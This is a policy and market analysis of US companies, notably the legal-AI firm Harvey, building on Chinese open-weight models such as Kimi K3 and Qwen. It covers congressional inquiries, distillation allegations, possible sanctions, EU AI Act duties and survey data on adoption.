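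By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek on government devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). These measures concern government equipment and networks, so they don't affect what a law firm runs on its own systems.

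### The inquiry into Airbnb

Congress can put pressure on a company that has broken no rule, as it did with Airbnb. On 29 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, about the company's use of Qwen in customer service. Chesky had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap".

The committees gave Airbnb two weeks to answer eight requests, and another week to send staff for a briefing. They asked which Chinese models Airbnb used or was testing, and where customers' data went. They requested internal comparisons with other models, including any board presentations, and all communications with Chinese developers. Airbnb had to say whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors before Airbnb used them, and whether it had looked into the origin of the training data. If it had skipped the backdoor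 check, the committees wanted any internal messages about that decision.

Most of the test results in the letter were for DeepSeek's models. The committees argued that Qwen must have the same faults because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese content rules. The shared rules are a reason to test Qwen, but they don't show how it behaves.

On 31 July, the committees extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash. In their letter to the company, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models because they cost less and allow more customisation. The committees had also questioned Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

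The inquiry ended with a report on 20 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

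Airbnb still used Chinese models in November. It told Reuters that it ran "only a limited number" of them, all through American providers, and that most of its AI work used American models. This description is more defensive than Chesky's, but it doesn't show whether Airbnb had cut back, because the company gave no earlier figures.

Harvey was not among the companies the committees named. If it received the same letter and Tenet ran on an American host, Harvey could easily describe where the data went. The questions about backdoors and training data would be harder to answer, because Harvey has published no security evaluation of K3's weights and Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it trained K3 on.

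### The distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many tasks, saves its answers, and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones. Developers often distill their own models or open ones. Harvey used the same basic method in its trial with Qwen3.5-27B, which learned from other models' successful attempts. American officials object to Chinese companies distilling closed models at scale without permission.

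In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict. TechCentral.ie reported that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies over their use of such chips. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation in letters to lawmakers earlier in the year.

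The public evidence is more general than the accusation. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect American models' outputs. The Decoder also cites test results as evidence. K3 does well on general tasks but is much worse at hacking than the best American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so The Decoder argues that a model trained on Claude's answers would have few hacking examples to learn from.

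That pattern fits distillation, but it would also appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills. Even if Moonshot used Fable's outputs, these accounts don't show how much K3 gained from them.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on behalf of the industry. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry said they lack evidence and a legal basis. It also accused the US of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment for a November article on the dispute.

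A company that builds on K3 did not open the alleged fraudulent accounts, so it has not broken Anthropic's terms of service by using the weights. American trade secrets law could still apply, because it can make a company liable for using a secret it had reason to know someone else had obtained improperly. Such a case would be difficult to win, because Anthropic would have to show that answers it sold to customers contained secrets and that those secrets ended up in K3.

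Government action is the more realistic danger for Harvey. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The dispute could also affect future base models. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its new defences cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. If Moonshot did depend on distillation, K3's successors may improve more slowly.

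### How a restriction could reach Harvey

No government could switch off the copies of K3 that companies have already downloaded. But Harvey also needs the right to sell what it builds, a host willing to run it, and customers who are allowed to use it.

A ban on commercial use would therefore end Tenet as a product. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* argues that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible. That might help someone running a model privately, but Harvey has publicly named its base model and sells to lawyers, who would be unlikely to use an illegal product.

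The government's power to impose such a ban is uncertain. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who suggests that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, but that power applies more clearly to a host's contract with Moonshot than to a free download.

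Treasury sanctions on Moonshot would probably affect Tenet through its host, Fireworks. Harvey pays nothing for the K3 licence, so it could argue that using its existing copy isn't doing business with Moonshot. But if Fireworks has a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot, it would have to stop paying and could then lose its right to sell access to K3. Harvey could rent chips and run Tenet itself, if its product didn't also need an agreement with Moonshot. Even then, many law firms would avoid a sanctioned company's model rather than rely on a legal argument about existing copies.

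The Entity List is a weaker measure because it mainly restricts exports to listed companies, although Axios reported that adding Chinese labs to it would effectively cut off American access. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, was already on the list, and Harvey still trained two specialist models on GLM-5.2. Listing Moonshot would probably leave Tenet usable too, but Harvey and Fireworks would have to be careful about sending software or technical help to Moonshot.

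A rule forbidding cloud hosts to run Chinese models for customers could have much the same effect as a ban. Harvey would still have its model's weights, but few other places to run a model of K3's size. The November rule on remote access to chips does not forbid hosts to run Chinese models.

Contract terms could affect Harvey even without a new law. A defence company could tell its outside lawyers to keep its files away from Chinese models, and they would have to comply or lose the client. Harvey could meet this demand by sending that client's work to another model, provided it could show which model had handled each file. A federal contract clause covering everything a contractor uses would be harder to satisfy, because the contractor might ask its law firm to stop using Tenet altogether.

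If Harvey had to replace K3, it would need to train a new adapter. Based on the earlier estimate, the computing would cost about $1.1 million. Training might take about two months, plus time for testing.

The higher cost of running the new model could matter more. Muse Spark Open, the American model that outscored K3 in the November tests, cost $9.49 more per task. At that rate, the added running cost would exceed the cost of the training run after about 116,000 tasks.

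A ban on all Chinese models would also cover the merger, table and search systems, which Harvey built on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8. If Harvey had trained separate models for dozens of law firms on Chinese weights by then, it would have to replace each of those too.

### The European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Next Web reported that the European Commission's guidelines suggest counting a change as significant if it takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. If Harvey's changes exceeded that level, it would take on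 the provider's duties, but only for those changes.

The Next Web judged that Tenet's training was almost certainly well below this marker. A rough calculation supports that. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

K3 uses $N = 104$ billion weights per token. Moonshot trained its smaller predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens and probably used at least as many for K3. If $D = 15.5$ trillion tokens, K3's training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a third of that is $3.2 \times 10^{24}$.

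On the earlier estimate, two epochs of Tenet's training produced about 1.9 billion tokens. Generating each token, recalculating its probability and learning from it takes about ten operations per active weight. The table gives the result, along with two more cautious estimates:

| Assumption about Tenet's training | Operations | Share of K3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Two epochs, counting only generated text | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.02% |
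| The same, with ten times as much text read as written | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.2% |
| 150 chips at full 16-bit speed for two months | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20% |

The second estimate is probably the most realistic, and it puts Tenet at about 1/150 of the marker. The third is far too high, because chips rarely reach even half their theoretical speed in training and usually achieve much less when generating text. The two estimates based on token counts and the figure for K3's training all leave out the attention computation.

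Harvey would therefore not become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it would still have any duties that apply to the legal product it sells. A European law firm would have to rely on Moonshot for most of the documentation about the underlying model. That could be a problem, because the Act requires a summary of the training data even for open-source models, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's.

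### The arguments over restrictions

Supporters of restrictions fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models before anyone notices. The House report compares these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The report argues that models are harder to trace than the equipment, since companies can adapt and rename them.

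The comparison is more convincing about tracing than about replacement. Harvey already uses several suppliers and could probably retrain on another base model within months. China can't take back weights it has let companies publish. It could withhold later models, though, and the House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced ones.

Supporters also say the competition is unfair. According to the House report, Chinese developers copy American models, sustain heavy losses with state support, and charge prices that American developers struggle to match. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that China was using state policy and money to kill off competitors. Opponents reply that a ban would reduce competition. Axios warned that a ban could secure the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supply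 Harvey and compete with it.

On security, the House report cites breaches at South Korean banks in which an attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that capable open-weight models can be dangerous, but banning American companies from using them would not stop criminals from downloading them.

One argument against a ban is that there are few good American alternatives. According to a Hugging Face report cited by Chen, the largest new American open models had fewer than 130 billion weights in five of seven months of 2026. Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen that political friction was already hurting American companies. The House committees agree that there is a shortage and want the US to build its own open-weight models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models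 and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The shortage has eased since August. Reflection AI, an American startup, released Beam, with 501 billion weights, in early October, and Meta released Muse Spark Open later that month. A ban would now harm companies like Harvey less than when Harvey chose K3.

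Some proposals would regulate Chinese models without banning them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could sell it. Harvey could keep using K3 under this proposal if the model passed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also in Just Security, would combine testing and standards with direct action to weaken China's AI developers. This might leave K3 legal but make it harder for Moonshot to produce a successor.

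## How far US companies use Chinese open-weight models

By late 2026, many US companies were using Chinese open-weight models for some of their work, mostly where a cheaper model did the job well enough, but fewer had built products on them. Survey figures suggest that Chinese models accounted for only 3–4% of business spending on AI models. Companies usually give price as their reason for using them. Customisation matters more to the few that train models themselves, though they could also train American open models.

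### The argument in Global Times

People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, publishes Global Times. In the August article, Chen relies mainly on Tian Feng, the former SenseTime research dean, and quotes nobody who doubts that Chinese models are gaining ground. The argument can still be right, but a state newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Chinese developers have released models of almost every size, from Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights, to DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K3. Tian says American developers offer far fewer choices outside the middle of that range. A company can therefore pick a Chinese model that fits its computing budget and adapt it. Tian thinks this breadth is a bigger advantage than any single model's top score, and says professional buyers tend to put "performance, cost and business needs" ahead of "geopolitical rhetoric". The headline mentions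 only a "customization edge", although Tian also named performance and cost.

In its trials, Harvey trained Chinese models ranging from 9 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. Switching between sizes is harder than Tian's description of the range as one "technology ecosystem" suggests, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models come from different companies and have different designs and licences. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion weights. Alibaba and Tencent cover the full range.

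### The figures on model size

Chen's numbers come from a 14 August report by Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models. In almost every month of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model was bigger than any new American one. The largest new Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. The largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of seven months.

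Chen lists two American exceptions, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion weights) in May and June, and Inkling (952 billion) from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. If Inkling was the largest American model in a third month, the largest was below 130 billion in only four of the seven months. But Inkling may have come out in May or June, or after the seven months ended. Inkling has only about a third as many weights as K3.

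Accounts of the report differ on how many American models build on Chinese ones. Chen writes that "some" American releases above 100 billion weights build on Chinese models or use Chinese material, while The AI Wire's machine-drafted summary has "most". Chen's example, Inkling, is a weak one because it contains no Chinese weights. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, though it borrowed from the published design of DeepSeek V3 and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning.

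Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, while models with fewer than 1 billion make up 83%. No model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded.

A better sign of influence is how often developers modify a model and publish the result. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, compared with 82,506 for Google's. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November. That is about what the earlier pace would produce, so Qwen's popularity was growing steadily and didn't jump after the publicity about Chinese models in the summer. Many derivatives are probably conversions to a format that runs on ordinary computers, since The AI Wire counts 28,531 such conversions of Qwen models. These numbers don't show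 how many of the developers work for US companies.

### Companies that build products on Chinese weights

Harvey had trained a model on Chinese weights but was not known to be selling it. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, went further by launching Composer 2, trained from Kimi K2.5, in early 2026 and using a Kimi base again for Composer 2.5, according to 爱范儿. Composer 2 became the main model Anysphere offers under its own name.

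Anysphere did not name the base model at launch. Its identity became public only after an independent developer discovered it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Other companies may also be using Chinese models without disclosing it, so a list of known cases is probably incomplete.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was more open, acknowledging when it released its model SWE-1.7 that it had used Kimi K2.7. Outside the US, the British company Cosine trained a coding model on Kimi K2.6, and the Canadian company Thomson Reuters based its Thomson-1 model on Alibaba's Qwen. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson-1 will take over document-review tasks that used to run on Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic.

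Projects like Harvey's are still uncommon. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published a survey of US companies on 3 November. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports the survey's finding that only 10% of AI developers post-train models, up from 6% a year earlier. Of those, 91% rely on outside partners, as Harvey did with Fireworks.

### Companies that run Chinese models in production

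Airbnb is the best-documented case, because congressional investigators asked for details. It runs customised Qwen models on American servers. An assistant built on one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

According to Chen, Airbnb said in 2025 that its customer service agent had cut the average time to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds. Most of the saving probably comes from customers no longer waiting for a person. Another fast model could have achieved the same, so this isn't evidence that Qwen is better than an American model.

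It is unclear how much Airbnb depends on Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on it (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). The Lowy Institute counts Qwen as one of 13 models at Airbnb. By July 2026, after the congressional inquiry had begun, Airbnb was telling CNBC that its AI work "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" (Cheng, *China's cheap AI flood*, 2026). Chen's article, published a month later, does not mention this statement.

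DoorDash uses more Chinese models, but perhaps not heavily. It told the House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash counted a family as non-trivial if it had spent at least $5,000 running it, so its total spending on the 25 families could be as low as $125,000. One model is part of a larger system and could take six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

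The AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026).

### Companies that offer Chinese models or are still testing them

Snowflake announced on 18 August that it was offering models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Semafor reported that customers can have tasks automatically sent to these models when they are the cheapest or best option. This makes Chinese models available to many businesses, including some that would never have set one up themselves. But Snowflake has not published how many customers use them, so its decision is evidence only that it expects demand.

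Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, reported that the number of tokens GLM-5.2 processed daily on its platform grew about 27-fold in the first week after the model's release, and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. New models start with almost no use, so their first-week growth rates tend to be high.

In August, AT&T was still only examining Chinese models. Other open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family, already handled about 40% of its employees' AI queries, according to IT之家, which cited The Information.

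Other companies were also still testing open models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear describes an extensive experiment to find out where open models would save money. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the accounting firm PwC, told Kulp that open models were one of clients' top three topics, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point".

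Few companies have publicly refused to use Chinese models, and none discussed here has announced that it stopped using one for political reasons. This is only weak evidence that companies don't mind where a model comes from, because a company that rules out Chinese models has little reason to announce it, while one that saves money with them may want to tell investors.

### How large the Chinese share is

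Published measures of the Chinese share give very different results because they count different things:

| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, worldwide | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, all customers | Summer 2026 | More than 60% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, US companies | February to July 2026 | 30–46% |
| US companies' spending on open models | September 2026 | 89% |
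| Business spending on all models (rough estimate) | September 2026 | 3–4% |

The download share comes from Hugging Face's spring report, as relayed by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which also uses Hugging Face data, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025. By March 2026 their lead exceeded 400 million.

Downloads are a poor measure of business use. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files. An automated test that fetches a small model 1,000 times can add 1,000 downloads, while a host such as Fireworks may need to download K3 only once to serve it to thousands of customers.

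OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) gives the share of more than 60% and puts total traffic at over 20 trillion tokens a week. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that in the week to 1 November, Chinese models were ahead of American ones for the 27th week in a row. That run began in late April, but Cheng dates the first Chinese lead to February, so American models must have regained the lead at least once.

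The narrower OpenRouter figure is more relevant here because it covers only US companies. 凤凰网, citing CNBC, reported in July that Chinese models had processed more than 30% of these companies' tokens every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. In the first half of 2025, the share was 4.5%. This is strong evidence that use of Chinese models has grown among US companies on OpenRouter.

OpenRouter is also small. It processes 20 trillion tokens a week, or about 87 trillion a month, while Harvey alone used about 13 trillion in May. OpenRouter's figures also exclude work that companies do through direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers who sign up for a marketplace are probably more interested than most in comparing prices.

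The 89% comes from Menlo's survey. In September, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 US business decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. Kimi models accounted for 61% of spending on open models, DeepSeek for 15%, GLM for 11% and Qwen for 3%. Meta's Llama, the leading Western family, had 7%.

观察者网's headline misleadingly describes the 89% as money paid to Chinese AI. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Companies mostly pay hosts, many of them American, to run the models, and Moonshot receives only what a host has agreed to share.

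Open models were also a small part of the total. 观察者网 reports that their share rose from 11% to 19% in a year but doesn't make clear what the share measures. Menlo's other figures suggest it is a share of tokens. Open models processed about 2,900 trillion tokens a month at an average price of $0.13 per million, or about $4.5 billion a year. If that was 19% of all tokens, closed models processed about 12,400 trillion a month, which would cost about $104 billion a year at their average price of $0.70 per million. That is reasonably close to the $122.7 billion Menlo gives for spending on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Open models would then account for about 4% of spending, and Chinese models for 89% of that 4%.

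This estimate may be too low. Menlo Ventures (2025) excluded payments to hosts such as Fireworks from the previous year's market total and may have done so again. A survey of model spending can also easily miss companies that run models on their own chips, because their spending goes to hardware and electricity. But the Chinese share would have to be several times larger to threaten the American labs' position. The three largest American suppliers increased their share of business AI spending from 50% to 69% in the same year. The 19% share for open models only matches the share Menlo reported in 2024, before it fell.

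The survey also ranks Chinese models differently from Hugging Face. Qwen has the most derivatives on Hugging Face but only 3% of the spending in the survey. Small Qwen models are cheap to run, often on a company's own machines, while most users of K3 have to pay a host. Kimi's position has probably changed too. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* still described adoption of Kimi as quite limited.

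Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI spending through payment records instead of surveys. In its data, the share of AI-spending businesses that pay a model-serving platform, such as Fireworks, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Nolan. These platforms also serve American open models, so not all of these businesses use Chinese ones. The measure can also miss companies that use Chinese models through large cloud providers, Snowflake, or products like Cursor.

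In June, the businesses that Ramp found spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all AI-spending businesses, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. They don't seem to be leaving the American labs. In July, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, both slightly more than in June. Lindy's complete switch is therefore an exception. Most companies appear to add open models and keep their closed ones, as Harvey has done.

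### Why companies choose these models

Price is the reason companies most often give for using Chinese models. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune (2026). The Fanatics executive who objected to refusing Chinese models outright said "the cost aspect alone demands attention". UBS analysts found in June that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, according to 龙.

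Price also affects which American models businesses choose. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Many companies that leave an expensive model therefore move to a cheaper one from the same American lab.

How much a company saves by using a Chinese model depends on which models are compared. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a web page design test, and its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The strongest open models save less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a general index.

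Some companies care more about control. Nowlan worries that a lab could become a competitor, a risk Harvey also faces. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, compared using a closed model to renting a home and having your own model to buying one. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July, the company tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

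Customisation explains well why Harvey and Cursor chose Chinese models, but it can't explain most use of these models if only 10% of developers post-train models at all. Tian's remark about performance and cost describes most developers more accurately than the Global Times headline does.

A company could get low prices and control from an American open model if a good enough one existed. The House Homeland Security Committee, which is unsympathetic to China, finds that none is yet good enough at a competitive price. In the latest independent ranking reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

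Geopolitical concerns still influence what companies do. AT&T had not adopted any Chinese models. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers and Snowflake hosts its Chinese models itself, which reduces the risk of sending data to China. With that risk reduced, both companies chose models on price. Their choices don't show that they would accept a Chinese company's own service, or that a defence contractor would accept Chinese weights on any server.

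### Whether American models could replace them

Tian's argument about range has weakened since August, because American developers no longer leave the upper part of the range almost empty. By the end of October, companies could download at least four American models with more than 500 billion weights: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, Reflection AI's Beam and Meta's Muse Spark Open. None of these models is as large as K3.

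Raschka calculated in December, however, that they had not caught up with the best Chinese models in general ability. A company that only needs to summarise support calls might not notice the difference, but one that wants to sell a coding agent probably would.

Harvey's work with Muse Spark Open is the most direct evidence of how a US company responds when a comparable American base model becomes available. Within six weeks of the model's release, Harvey reported that a post-trained version had achieved the company's best result yet on its own legal test. This suggests that Harvey chose K3 because it was the strongest base model it could get at the time, rather than because it preferred Chinese models. Harvey has not said it will drop K3, and K3's much lower cost per task is a reason to keep it.

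Price is likely to be the bigger obstacle to switching to American models for companies like Lindy and DoorDash. They could switch quickly, since DoorDash can replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, but they would have little reason to pay more for an American model of similar quality. Snowflake's automatic routing would send tasks to an American open model as soon as it was the cheapest model able to do them.

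There is little data yet on whether the new American models have changed what companies buy. In the last week of October, about two weeks after Meta released Muse Spark Open, four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter were still Chinese. Menlo's respondents answered in September, before Meta and Reflection AI released their models.
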